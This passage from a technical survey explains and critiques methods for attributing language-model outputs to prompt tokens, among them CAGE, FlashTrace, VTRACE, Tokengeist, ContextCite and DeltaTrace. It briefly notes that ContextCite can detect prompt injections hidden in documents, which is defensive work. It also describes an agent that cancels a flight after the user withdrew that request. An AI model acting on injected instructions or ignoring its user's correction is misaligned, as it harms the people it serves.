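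Estimating this average requires generating more reasoning for the same prompt. If the model has to reach the same answer again, an answer with a probability of 2% takes about 50 attempts on average. Zhou and colleagues avoid this wait during training by sampling only the reasoning, appending the known answer and using the answer's probability as a weight. An analyst could do the same, but each sample would still require generating new text one token at a time, whereas row attribution needs only the existing response.

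### Different questions about the same response

Nguyen treats the dispute as a confusion between questions. Attribution scores have no fixed meaning for a model that generates text, he argues, until the analyst has stated what he calls an attribution contract. It consists of five choices, whose initials spell SCOPE:

- the **score** to explain, such as a logit or a log-probability
- the **conditioning**, meaning what stays fixed during the calculation
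- the **output** to explain, which can be one token, a passage or the whole response
- the generative **process**, here one token after another
- the **eligible features**, meaning the tokens that can receive credit.

Nguyen describes three common contracts for models that write one token at a time. They share the same process and differ in the other choices.

| Contract | Score | Held fixed | Eligible tokens |
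|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | log-probability of one token | nothing | prompt and generated prefix |
| Prompt-conditioned | log-probability of one token | generated prefix | prompt |
| Span-level prompt | log-probability of a whole passage | that passage | prompt |

Row attribution follows the span-level contract when it covers a whole response and the prefix is held fixed. When it covers only the answer's tokens, it adds up several prompt-conditioned attributions. The gradient of $\log p(y \mid x)$ fits none of the three contracts, because it fixes the answer and lets the reasoning vary. Nguyen says that his list is not exhaustive, and the five choices are enough to describe this gradient too.

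The contracts change how one should read the results from Pan and colleagues. Under the local next-token contract, a share of 90% for the reasoning may be accurate, because the answer's tokens do depend mostly on the steps just before them. The low recovery rate could be accurate too, because the assignments in the prompt may add little once the reasoning contains the right value. In the pens example, zero is the correct score for "7" if the question is what the prompt adds to the second 12 when the first is already there. The recovery rate counts this score as a failure because it measures whether the attribution finds where the value originally came from.

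Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, similarly distinguish causal effects within one given piece of reasoning from effects on the distribution of reasoning the model might produce. Their method, AttriCoT, measures the first kind. In its basic form, it removes one sentence or other unit at a time from the prompt or the response and measures how the average log-probability of each later unit changes. This takes one forward pass per unit. Measuring the second kind requires generating new reasoning, which they say takes significantly more computation. They prefer the first kind for explaining the particular steps a user sees. But because AttriCoT keeps the original text, it can't show what the model would have written if the prompt had been different.

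Nguyen's reply settles whether the scores are wrong. Scores that correctly answer one question can be misread as the answer to another, as in the self-attribution fallacy, where a user sees high scores on the generated prefix and concludes that the prompt did not matter. The reply also sets a standard for tests, which should change only the eligible tokens, keep the conditioning in place and measure the same score that the method explained. Pan and colleagues' main experiments do not meet this standard, because their versions of the older methods explain only the answer, while their deletion tests measure the probability of the reasoning and the answer together.

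The reply is less convincing as a way to reconcile row attribution with CAGE. Nguyen says that CAGE belongs to a different contract because generated tokens are eligible for credit. But both methods return scores only for the prompt tokens. The difference is that row attribution holds the reasoning fixed, while CAGE lets credit pass through it to the prompt. For someone who wants to know where an answer came from, these are competing methods, and the contract does not determine which is better.

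Nguyen leaves the analyst to decide which question to ask. In his example of a false statement in a summary, that choice affects what gets repaired. Scores over all the preceding text can point to a problem in how the model continues its own writing, while scores over the source document, with the summary held fixed, can point to a passage that the model misread.

Holding the summary fixed can also hide the source of an error. Suppose a company report says that profits fell, but the summary says early on that they rose and later adds that shareholders welcomed the growth. The later sentence is false, but it follows naturally from the earlier one. With the earlier sentence held fixed, the report may get little credit for the later one, even though the error began with a misreading of the report. To find the source, the analyst would have to attribute the earlier sentence too, or use a method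 that passes credit back through it.

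## Tracing influence back through generated tokens

Row attribution discards the scores assigned to generated tokens. Tracing methods pass those scores back to the earlier tokens that influenced the generated ones. If an answer depends on a reasoning step, the sources of that step get part of the credit for the answer. Tracing methods differ mainly in how many routes they follow through the response and whether they follow them token by token or in larger units.

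### CAGE adds up every route

CAGE, short for Context Attribution via Graph Explanations, accepts any base attribution. Walker and Ewetz compute it in four steps:

1. Fill the attribution table, with columns for generated tokens as well as prompt tokens.
2. Set every negative score to zero.
3. Divide each row by its total, so that it sums to 1.
4. Multiply the scores along each route from a prompt token to the token being explained, and add up the products.

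If $T_{ij}$ is the score of token $j$ in the row for token $i$, steps 2 and 3 give

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(T_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik}, 0)}.$$

Each entry is now the share of a token's credit that goes to one earlier token. These shares form a graph, with an arrow from each token to every later token it helped to predict. Credit moves backward along the arrows, and since no arrows lead into the prompt tokens, all of it ends up on them.

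The earlier worked table has the rows g1 (0.90, 0.10), g2 (0.10, 0.20, 0.70) and g3 (0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60). They contain no negative scores and already sum to 1, so only step 4 remains. Four routes lead from each prompt token to g3:

| Route to g3 | From p1 | From p2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Through g1 | 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.180 | 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.020 |
| Through g2 | 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.060 | 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.120 |
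| Through g1, then g2 | 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.378 | 0.10 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.042 |
| Total | 0.668 | 0.332 |

p2 has a higher direct score than p1 (0.15 versus 0.05), but p1's CAGE score is twice p2's. More than half of p1's CAGE score comes from the longest route, which runs from p1 through g1 and g2 to g3. Each token on that route was the main source of the next.

The French translation shows why this can be useful. In the row for "noir", "dog" has a direct score of 0.2 and "black" has 1.8. CAGE assigns 0.38 of the credit to "dog" and 0.62 to "black", because "noir" also depends on "chien" and "est", and most of the credit for those two words goes back to "dog". This fits the grammar, since "noir" is masculine to agree with "chien", which the model had already written.

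Listing the routes is impossible for longer texts. A route to the 300th generated token can include or skip each of the 299 before it, so there are $2^{299}$ routes from every prompt token. Matrix multiplication adds them up without listing them. Let $A$ have one row and one column for every token, with rows of zeros for the prompt. The entries of $A^2$ are then the totals over all two-step routes, those of $A^3$ the totals over all three-step routes, and so on:

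$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series ends after finitely many terms because tokens depend only on earlier tokens. In each row of $Y$ for a generated token, the prompt scores sum to 1.

To explain several tokens, CAGE adds their rows of $Y$. For the whole response in the worked table, p1 gets 2.30 and p2 gets 0.70, compared with 1.05 and 0.45 under row attribution. These totals count influence on early tokens more than once, so CAGE is better suited to explaining an answer on its own than the probability of the whole response.

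### The single-row formula

Walker and Ewetz also give a formula for explaining one token, $\tau$, without computing the whole matrix:

$$a^{\tau} = A_{\tau} + \sum_{i < \tau} A_{\tau i} A_i,$$

where $A_i$ is the row for token $i$. With the original rows of $A$, this formula covers only routes of one or two steps. For g3 it gives p1 0.05 + 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.29 and p2 0.15 + 0.02 + 0.12 = 0.29. The scores add up to 0.58 instead of 1, and the missing 0.42 belongs to the route through both g1 and g2.

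Working backwards gives the correct result only if the coefficients are updated at each step. The row for g3 starts with 0.20 for g1 and 0.60 for g2. Replacing the 0.60 with g2's own sources raises p1 to 0.11, p2 to 0.27 and g1 to 0.62. The next step must replace this 0.62, not the original 0.20, with g1's sources. This gives 0.668 for p1 and 0.332 for p2, as in the matrix calculation. Anyone implementing CAGE can catch the mistake of using the old value by checking that the prompt scores sum to 1.

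### FlashTrace treats a passage as one target

A token-level table takes a long time to compute for a response with thousands of reasoning tokens. Walker and Ewetz reduce the work by scoring sentences instead of tokens. Pan and colleagues keep separate scores for the source tokens but combine all the tokens being explained into one target.

FlashTrace uses the vectors that attention blocks move between positions. If $z$ is the vector contributed by a source token and $y$ is the resulting vector at the target position, the score is

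$$\text{prox}(z, y) = \max\big(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z \rVert_1\big),$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. The score measures how much $y$ would shrink without $z$. For $y = (3, 1)$ and $z = (2, 0)$, the sum falls from 4 to 2, so the score is 2. If removing $z$ would make $y$ larger, the score is 0. FlashTrace takes this measure from earlier methods, including Information Flow Routes (IFR), which explain one token at a time.

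The saving comes from the way attention works. Source token $j$ sends the vector $\alpha_{ij} v_j$ to target token $i$, and $v_j$ is the same for every target. For a passage $S$, the total is therefore

$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij} v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}.$$

If three answer tokens attend to a prompt token with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, FlashTrace adds the weights and multiplies the prompt token's vector $v_j$ by 0.6 once. It compares the result with the sum of the three target vectors, then combines the scores from all heads and layers into one distribution over the preceding tokens. The number of compute-heavy vector operations no longer depends on the length of the passage.

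But measuring the proximity of summed vectors can give a different result from summing their separate proximities. If two target vectors are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), they add up to zero and no source gets credit for either. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that opposing vectors could cancel this way, but did not see it harm their results.

A single pass from the answer leaves much of the credit on the reasoning tokens. FlashTrace then runs a second pass with the whole reasoning as its target, weighting each reasoning token by its score from the first pass. If $w_I^{(k)}$ contains the prompt scores from pass $k$, counting from 0, and $\rho_k$ is the share of that pass's credit on reasoning tokens, the final scores are

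$$w_{\text{final}} = w_I^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w_I^{(1)} + \rho_0 \rho_1\, w_I^{(2)} + \cdots.$$

The worked table shows how this compares with CAGE. Treat g1 and g2 as the reasoning and g3 as the answer, and assume that each pass simply takes a weighted average of the rows. The first pass leaves 0.80 of the credit on the reasoning, with three times as much on g2 as on g1. The second pass averages their rows in that proportion, which gives p1 0.300, p2 0.175 and g1 0.525. The combined scores are

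- p1: 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.300 = 0.29
- p2: 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.175 = 0.29.

CAGE's incomplete formula produces the same tie because, like one extra pass, it follows only routes with at most one generated token in between. A second extra pass would change the scores to 0.668 and 0.332. The real algorithm only approximates these scores because proximity is not linear.

### How much the extra passes help

Pan and colleagues use one extra pass in their main experiments because they say it resolves most of the dependencies in the reasoning. They tested this on 100 responses to MorehopQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning. Their measure, RISE, is the average probability of the original response as one removes prompt tokens, starting with the highest-scored, so a lower value is better.

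| Extra passes | RISE |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0.128 |
| 2 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.133 |

The paper reports that attribution performs poorly without extra passes and that one extra pass improves it significantly, but these figures show no improvement. A related measure that also accounts for the size of the scores improved only from 0.209 to 0.205. The extra pass does move credit from the reasoning to the prompt, so the problem may be the test. RISE here measures the combined probability of the reasoning and the answer, which can be explained without tracing.

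Pan and colleagues also compared FlashTrace with exhaustive tracing, which uses IFR to attribute every reasoning token separately and is close to token-level CAGE. Exhaustive tracing took 11.2 seconds per response and had a RISE of 0.116, while FlashTrace with one extra pass took 0.72 seconds and had a RISE of 0.128. FlashTrace's score is 10% worse, though they describe the two as matching. That gap is twice the difference between FlashTrace's scores with zero and three extra passes, so merging the reasoning into one target seems to worsen the score more than stopping the recursion early does.

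Waiting 11 seconds is reasonable for a single important answer of this length. Pan and colleagues suggest the exhaustive version for precise token-level evidence. They found that FlashTrace works best when the evidence is in a few clear places. When many tokens each contribute a little, it spreads the credit thinly and can leave important ones out of the top ranks, and formatting tokens sometimes get more credit than their meaning justifies.

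### VTRACE extends the path sum to images

VTRACE, by Yuan and colleagues, follows all the routes in a response to a prompt that contains both an image and text. It first scores the link between each pair of tokens, where an image token represents a small patch of the picture. The score is high if the vector from the source token points in the same direction as the total change that attention makes at the receiving token. Before comparing them, VTRACE subtracts the average vector of all the image tokens from each image token, and does the same for the prompt's text tokens using their own average, so that the score reflects what distinguishes a token from others of its kind.

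VTRACE sets negative links to zero, averages over the layers and divides the whole table by its largest entry. With $\widehat{W}$ for the result, the path sum is

$$R = \gamma \widehat{W} + \gamma^2 \widehat{W}^2 + \gamma^3 \widehat{W}^3 + \cdots = (I - \gamma \widehat{W})^{-1} - I.$$

The factor $\gamma$ can discount long routes. At $\gamma = 0.5$, a three-step route counts for an eighth of its product. In the worked table, whose largest entry is 0.9, p1 then scores 0.17 and p2 scores 0.13. At $\gamma = 1$ they score 0.87 and 0.40, so p1's lead depends heavily on the discount. Yuan and colleagues use $\gamma = 1$, which did best in their tests and applies no discount beyond the division by the largest entry. When they added the same path sum to IFR, a $\gamma$ of about 0.5 worked best.

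Unlike CAGE, VTRACE includes links between prompt tokens, so a route can lead from an image patch to a word in the question and then to the answer. No token is selected along such a route, because the information passes through the vector at the word's position. These routes are part of the prompt's direct effect, which a single link in $\widehat{W}$ does not capture. This may explain why the path sum helps even when the target is the whole response. Without the path sum, RISE worsened from 0.187 to 0.273 when the test removed both image and text tokens.

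The final score of token $r$ also counts the routes that pass through it:

$$u_r = \big(1 + \text{In}(r)\big)\, \text{Out}(r),$$

where $\text{In}(r)$ is the total from all earlier tokens to $r$, and $\text{Out}(r)$ is the total from $r$ to the tokens being explained. One route can therefore earn credit for several tokens, so the scores rank the tokens but do not divide a fixed amount among them.

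Longer routes matter especially for the image. It received 0.7% of the answer's credit through direct links, 6.2% through routes of up to eight steps and 8.5% through all routes. To set the balance between image and text scores, VTRACE measures how much the log-probability of the response falls without the image, without the text and without both. Suppose these drops are 20, 50 and 60. Removing the image causes a drop of 20 if it is removed first and 10 if the text is already gone, for an average of 15. The same average for the text is 45, so the image's share is 25%. If the path scores add up to 2 for the image and 18 for the text, VTRACE multiplies the image scores by 3 to reach that share. This doesn't change how the image patches rank against each other.

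### Tokengeist traces whole turns of a conversation

Many systems now use language models as agents, which call external tools and act on the results over many turns. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline agent that promises a customer a full refund from travel insurance. The promise depended on an earlier turn in which the agent decided that the customer was eligible. That decision combined the customer's health reason with a field in the booking record, which the agent had found using an ID the customer supplied near the start. When Tang and colleagues attributed the promise directly to the whole conversation, the highest score went to a tool result that confirmed the cancellation but contained nothing about insurance.

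Tokengeist starts from a passage in one of the agent's turns. It scores every earlier sentence with a base attribution and gives each turn the score of its best sentence. It then follows the three highest-scoring turns, and the next step depends on who wrote them:

- At a user or system turn, it stops and records the turn as an original source.
- At a tool result, it moves to the agent's turn that called the tool, without computing an attribution, because the model did not write the result.
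- At one of the agent's own turns, it attributes that whole turn to the turns before it and repeats the process.

Tokengeist searches back at most eight steps, then removes every link that scores less than 85% of the strongest link from the same turn. It never multiplies scores along a route, so its output shows which turns depended on which rather than listing prompt scores. With attention as the base attribution, tracing a passage in shorter conversations took about 0.6 seconds, three to four times as long as a direct attribution.

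Tang and colleagues tested this on 3,592 passages from two collections of tool-using conversations, ConFETTI and TauBench. They measured source recall, the share of the original sources in a reference graph that the method finds. With attention weights averaged over all layers and heads as the base attribution, recursion raised source recall from 11–38% to 82–94% across four models and both collections. With AttnTrace, one of the other base attributions they tested, which repeats the attribution on random parts of the context, recursion raised recall from 14–55% to 38–92%.

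The links between turns also became more accurate, which matters because a method can raise its recall just by returning more turns. With averaged attention, the links' F1 score, which penalises both missing and wrong links, rose from 38 to 70 on ConFETTI and from 19 to 53 on TauBench. Some of this gain comes from the rule that connects tool results to tool calls, which without recursion raised F1 to 57 on ConFETTI and 30 on TauBench. Source recall on TauBench rose only from 15% to 16% with that rule, but reached 87% with recursion.

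The comparison favours recursion by design, because direct attribution stops after one step. The longest routes in the reference graphs average 3.6 steps on ConFETTI and 6.9 on TauBench. Distance in the conversation does not explain the difference. Among ConFETTI sources within four turns of the passage, direct attention found 65% of those one step away in the graph but 30% of those two or three steps away.

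Recursion also raised source recall for a scorer that compares the meaning of sentences and never looks inside the model being explained, from 59% to 81% on ConFETTI and from 40% to 77% on TauBench. High recall therefore shows that a method can find where information appeared earlier, but not that the model used it in the way the graph suggests. In TauBench, the attention weights came from smaller open models, although GPT-4.1 had written the agent's turns. Tang and colleagues repeated the test on turns that two of the smaller models had rewritten themselves, and recursion still helped. For Llama-3.1-8B on TauBench, source recall rose from 31% to 89%, although the passages that qualified for this test had shorter chains than average.

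Tracing can also find the source of a mistake. In one conversation, a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and a hotel, then says to cancel only the hotel, but the agent cancels the flight anyway. The trace should lead to the original request, which the agent followed, and not to the correction it ignored. With averaged attention, recursion raised the F1 score for finding the turns behind wrong or unsupported passages from 0.16 to 0.66.

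### How far to trust the reference graphs

Language models drew nearly all the graphs that Tang and colleagues measured these results against. GPT-5.4 chose the passages and drew a first graph for each. Three newer models, GPT-5.6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol, then drew their own graphs for the same passages using improved instructions.

An automatic check found a formal defect in 18.9% of GPT-5.4's graphs, such as a quotation that did not match the cited turn or a cause that came after its effect. Three authors separately reviewed 100 of these graphs and accepted 95% as correct or nearly so. They gave identical verdicts on 64, and the near-perfect agreement the paper reports came after they discussed the other 36.

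The three newer models agreed closely on which turns belonged in each graph, with pairwise F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.93. For 44 passages, no two models agreed well enough, so one author chose among the candidate graphs without knowing which model had produced each one. The same author settled 8 borderline cases. For the rest, a majority vote selected one model's graph. The final set of 3,970 graphs had no formal defects.

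This process probably removed most careless errors, but it gives less assurance about errors the annotators share. All four are GPT models, so they may misread a conversation in the same way. The human review covered the first set of graphs, but the released graphs come mainly from the newer models. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that no person drew a graph from scratch, and that their scores measure agreement with an annotation standard, not with the model's internal causes.

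### Discarding negative scores

CAGE, FlashTrace and VTRACE all set negative contributions to zero, which removes the evidence that a token worked against what the model wrote. Suppose p2 makes g1 more likely but directly makes g2 less likely:

| Token explained | p1 | p2 | g1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 0 | 1 | |
| g2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Keeping the signs and summing over the routes to g2 gives p1 a score of 1 and p2 a score of −1 + 1 × 1 = 0, because p2's negative direct influence cancels its positive influence through g1. CAGE drops the −1 and rescales the second row to 0.5, 0 and 0.5. Both prompt tokens then score 0.5, which hides p2's negative direct influence on g2.

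Walker and Ewetz accept that negative scores can carry valuable information. They suppress them because, they argue, multiplying such scores along a route makes signs flip, sizes grow and information cancel out. They add that other methods, including some forms of relevance propagation, suppress negative signals too. This precedent is only partial, since the basic rule for relevance propagation keeps negative shares, as in the earlier example with 9 and −3.

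The worry about growing sizes is justified when the rows do not sum to 1. If every row totals 2 and each token depends only on the one before it, a credit of 1 doubles at each step and reaches 1,024 after ten steps. Normalisation prevents this but hides how strong each influence was, just as it hid how weak the score of "dog" for "Le" was in the French table.

Walker and Ewetz tested both choices on 100 MorehopQA questions with Qwen3-8B:

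| Base attribution | CAGE (RISE) | Without normalising rows | Negative scores kept as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.214 |
| Attention × Integrated Gradients | 0.351 | 0.346 | 0.354 |

They conclude that relaxing either rule consistently makes the scores worse. Normalising the rows clearly helped perturbation, but it made the result slightly worse for attention multiplied by Integrated Gradients. Keeping the negative scores made little further difference in either case, so the signed graphs that Walker and Ewetz suggest as future work may still be worth trying.

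### Why a product of scores is not an effect

CAGE's path sum multiplies along routes, as the chain rule does, but it uses a different factor for the prompt's effect on an earlier token. In the chain rule, that factor is the rate at which the selected token's embedding changes with the prompt, which is zero. CAGE instead uses the prompt's share of the score for the token's probability. It then assumes that the token's contribution to later text divides among the token's sources in the same shares.

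This assumption fails when one unit of text carries several pieces of information. In the pens example, suppose the model writes "The total is 12 blue pens" as one sentence, with scores of 3 for "blue" and 1 each for "7" and "5". If the answer depends only on the number in that sentence, "blue" still gets 60% of the credit. With a separate row for "12", the credit would go to "7" and "5" instead. Walker and Ewetz run CAGE on sentences, and Tokengeist attributes whole turns, so both can make this mistake.

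A prompt word's effect on a token's probability also differs from its effect on whether the model selects that token. Suppose removing one word lowers a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.90. Greedy selection still picks the token, so the removal doesn't affect later text through it. Suppose removing another word lowers a different token's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 and raises its only rival to 0.51. Greedy selection now picks the rival, which may change all the later text. Yet the first removal has the larger score when measured by the drop in log-probability, 0.095 compared with 0.040.

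The indirect effect also depends on what the model would have written instead. In the earlier case, "yes" had a probability of 0.9 after either reasoning step, A or B, so the prompt $x$ had no effect on that probability. But a perturbation method compares A with a blank, not with B. If the probability of "yes" falls to 0.1 when the step is blank, the row for "yes" assigns its credit to A, the row for A assigns its credit to $x$, and CAGE gives $x$ the full score of 1. The attribution table contains no information about B, so readers can't detect this error from the table.

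Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as a structured abstraction, not as an interpretation of the model's internal computation. They defend its linear propagation by pointing out that other methods, including Integrated Gradients, simplify in similar ways. But scores from Integrated Gradients add up to a measurable change in one function, whereas p1's score of 0.668 does not correspond to a difference between any two runs of the model.

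Pan and colleagues likewise say that FlashTrace measures how much of a token's representation reaches the target, not a direct causal effect. They use deletion tests to show that the scores still predict which tokens matter. Those tests keep the response fixed, so they do not measure how the prompt affects which tokens the model selects.

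## Attributing the whole response at once

An attribution table splits a response into single-token predictions, which the analyst must then recombine. Other methods treat the whole response as one output, but they differ in how they handle that output when the prompt changes.

| Approach | Question it answers | Required access | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescoring: keep the response and recompute its probability | How does the prompt affect the probability of this text? | Probabilities for a supplied text, and for some methods the model's internals | Usually one forward pass per altered prompt |
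| Regeneration: have the model write a new response | What would the model have written instead? | Text output | At least one full response per altered prompt |
| Softening: replace token selection with something differentiable | How does a small change in the prompt affect a smoothed or average output? | Weights and gradients | Backward passes through the whole generation or through many sampled responses |

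### Rescoring the same response

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random sets of sentences from the documents in a prompt and measure how the probability of the original response changes. Each sentence has an even chance of removal in each round. Let $v$ be a list of ones and zeros recording which of the $d$ sentences remain, and let $f(v)$ be the probability of the response given what is left. ContextCite rescales this probability and fits a linear model to $n$ rounds:

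$$g(v) = \log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)}, \qquad \min_{w,\, b} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big( g(v_i) - b - w \cdot v_i \big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j|.$$

The weight $w_j$ is the score of sentence $j$. The rescaling spreads out probabilities close to 1. For example, a rise from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.009 to the log-probability but 2.3 to $g$. A long response has a tiny probability, so $1 - f$ is almost exactly 1 and $g$ is almost equal to the log-probability.

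The last term of the formula, the LASSO penalty, pushes most weights to exactly zero. This suits the news summaries and question answering that Cohen-Wang and colleagues studied, where few sentences changed the probability of a generated statement by a factor of two or more when removed. The penalty therefore lets ContextCite use fewer rounds than there are sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, it used 32 rounds for 98 sentences and found two that mattered. The effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects, so a linear model fitted well.

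ContextCite needs only the probability of a supplied text, not gradients or attention weights. It can help find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document to take over the model's response. In two kinds of attack, it gave the injected text the highest score more than 95% of the time. ContextCite can also explain a single sentence of a response, but it holds the earlier sentences fixed, so it misses influence that passed through them. Row attribution has the same limitation when it covers only the answer.

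Thirty-two passes per response add up for someone who has to explain thousands of responses. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid the repeated removals by learning to predict their effects from attention weights. Their method, AT2, starts from the observation that attention heads, the parallel units within an attention block, differ in how useful they are. When a model listed the distances of three field goals in an American football game, one head had high weights on exactly those numbers in the source text, while others had high weights on seemingly unrelated words. Averaging all the heads buries the useful ones. AT2 instead gives each head its own coefficient:

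$$s_j = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h} \, a_{\ell h}(j).$$

Here $a_{\ell h}(j)$ is the attention from the response to source $j$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the response's tokens. To learn the coefficients $\theta$, AT2 removes random sets of tokens from the prompts of 2,000 training examples, 32 times per example. It then chooses the coefficients whose predictions correlate best with the measured changes.

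Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes, as many as running ContextCite with 32 rounds on 2,000 responses. After that, scoring a response takes less than half the time of one forward pass. AT2 therefore saves computation only for people who explain more than about 2,000 responses from the same model. It also requires access to the model's attention weights. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as coefficients learned from the task itself, so the same coefficients can be used for many tasks. Because AT2 never alters the prompt it is explaining, its scores are only predictions of what removal would do. A user who needs certainty about one sentence can remove it and check the effect.

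### Prompt words that can replace each other

Removing one part of the prompt at a time fails when another part carries the same information. Suppose two sentences both state the fact that a response repeats, and $g$ is 3 if at least one of them is present and −3 if neither is. Removing either sentence alone doesn't change $g$, so each gets a score of zero. ContextCite removes both in about a quarter of its rounds and, without its penalty, would give each a weight of 3. It finds the right sentences, but its linear model cannot express that either one is enough. The model predicts 4.5 instead of 3 with both present, and −1.5 instead of −3 with both missing.

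*JoPA* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) searches directly for prompt tokens that matter jointly. An earlier version, *XPrompt* (2024), illustrates the problem with scoring words individually, using the prompt "Write a story about a doctor and his patient." A model can guess "patient" from "doctor" and "doctor" from "patient", so removing either word alone has little effect, and the word with the highest individual score is "his".

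The search looks for the $k$ tokens whose joint removal lowers the probability of the response most. Trying every combination is impractical, since a prompt of 100 tokens has 161,700 sets of three and about 75 million sets of five. The algorithm therefore uses gradients as a guide:

1. Run one backward pass to find how strongly the probability of the response reacts to masking each token.
2. Start with the $k$ tokens that have the largest gradients.
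3. Pick one token inside the set and one outside it at random, favouring large gradients, and swap them.
4. Rescore the response, keep the swap if its probability has fallen, and return to step 3.

Chang and colleagues considered letting the mask take values between 0 and 1, which would allow ordinary gradient descent. They rejected the idea because it needs many backward passes and rounding the result to 0s and 1s can introduce a large error.

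For sets of three tokens, the search took about 15 seconds per prompt on LLaMA-2 7B, compared with 1,170 to 1,807 seconds for Captum. Chang and colleagues say Captum took so long because it replays the response token by token. Captum also supports scoring the response in a single pass, which should close much of that gap.

On a set of news articles, masking the three tokens chosen by the search reduced the model's probability measure for the original response to 60% of its earlier value. Masking Captum's top three reduced it to 91%. This comparison favours the search because the search minimises that probability. A better test is to have the model write a new response without the masked tokens. The search also did better on this test: its new responses overlapped less with the originals, with a ROUGE-L score of 0.61 compared with 0.70 for Captum, where 1 means identical wording.

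The result is a set of tokens without individual scores. A user has to choose $k$ in advance and cannot tell whether one token contributed most of the effect.

### Secant slopes

DeltaTrace masks all the prompt tokens under study at once, then uses secant slopes to divide the measured change in the response's log-probability among them, giving each token its own score.

A derivative is the slope of a curve's tangent at one point, so it predicts only small changes. A secant is the straight line between two points on the curve, so its slope multiplied by the change in input gives the exact change in output. For the function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the tangent at $x = 2$ has slope 0. The secant from $x = 0$ to $x = 2$ has slope 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the full change of 1. Integrated Gradients gets the same slope by averaging many gradients between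 the two points, but the secant's slope can be calculated from the function's values at those points alone.

Many operations in a transformer have two inputs that change together. Attention multiplies a weight by a value, and replacing the prompt tokens changes both. Liang and colleagues use the averages of the two runs, marked here with bars:

$$\Delta(PV) = \bar{P} \, \Delta V + \Delta P \, \bar{V}.$$

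Suppose the weight $P$ rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the value $V$ from 1 to 2, so the product rises by 1, from 0.2 to 1.2. The change in value is multiplied by the average weight, which gives 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The change in weight is multiplied by the average value, which gives 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. These add up to the full change of 1. Ordinary derivatives at the real input would give 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4 and overshoot the change by 0.4.

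The softmax needs its own rule because raising one probability lowers the others. If option $i$ has probability $p_i$ with the real prompt and $p'_i$ with the masked one, Liang and colleagues base the rule on the logarithmic mean $m_i$ of the two:

$$m_i = \frac{p_i - p'_i}{\log (p_i / p'_i)}, \qquad \Delta p_i = m_i \left( \Delta z_i - \frac{\sum_j m_j \, \Delta z_j}{\sum_j m_j} \right).$$

If two options have equal scores and the first option's score rises by 1.386, its probability goes from 0.5 to 0.8. Multiplying the derivative at the new point, 0.16, by the change in score gives a rise of only 0.22, while the rule above gives the actual rise of 0.30.

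DeltaTrace applies such rules backward from the log-probability to the embeddings. Each rule accounts for the whole change in its operation's output, so the token scores add up to the measured total.

The calculation takes two forward runs and one backward pass. On 16 test examples with Qwen3-8B, it took 11.4 seconds in total, about the same as FlashTrace with one extra pass. DeltaTrace processes long texts in small blocks, so its extra memory grows in proportion to the text's length rather than its square. But it needs full access to the model and a separate rule for every kind of operation. Liang and colleagues had to derive new rules for Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent alternative to attention in Qwen3.5-9B.

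### Generating a new response

Rescoring can show that a response would have been less likely with another prompt, but not what the model would have written instead. In the pens example, rescoring keeps both 12s even if the prompt now mentions 8 blue pens instead of 7. The analyst has to run the model again to let the text in between change.

The output of such a run is text, and attribution needs a number. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, call a function that turns text into a number a scalarizer. Their framework, MExGen, drops parts of the prompt, collects new responses and measures how similar each one is to the original. The available measures include:

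- the cosine similarity between embeddings of the two texts
- BERTScore, which compares the texts using vectors from the language model BERT
- the probability that another language model gives to the original response after reading the new one
- the odds that the original response logically implies the new one.

Another option, the average log-probability of the original response, uses rescoring instead of regeneration.

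In an example from the paper, the prompt contains two sentences about Beyoncé and asks where she was born. The original answer is "She was born and raised in Houston." Given only the first sentence, the model answers that the information is not in the context, and the similarity to the original answer is 0.01. Removing "and raised" from the prompt changes the answer to "She was born in Houston", with a similarity of 0.4. Much of that drop comes from wording irrelevant to the question, since both answers name the correct city. A measure that checks for the city would better suit an analyst who cares only about that.

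Monteiro Paes and colleagues, in the 2024 version of their paper, found that ranking the parts of a prompt by log-probability gave clearly different results from ranking them by text similarity. They recommend log-probability where it is available, because its rankings did best when judged by other measures. Among the measures that need only text, BERTScore came closest to log-probability. Yet when 88 machine learning practitioners compared explanations, significantly more judged the BERTScore version more faithful. They were judging how convincing the highlighted words looked, which is weaker evidence than a measured effect. The models in these tests were also small by current standards, with 0.3 to 20 billion parameters.

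MExGen turns the similarities into scores by dropping one unit at a time or by fitting a linear model, much as ContextCite does. Its linear method, C-LIME, drops only a few units at once and can work well with 5 or 10 altered prompts per unit. To limit the number of units, MExGen first scores whole sentences or paragraphs and then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words.

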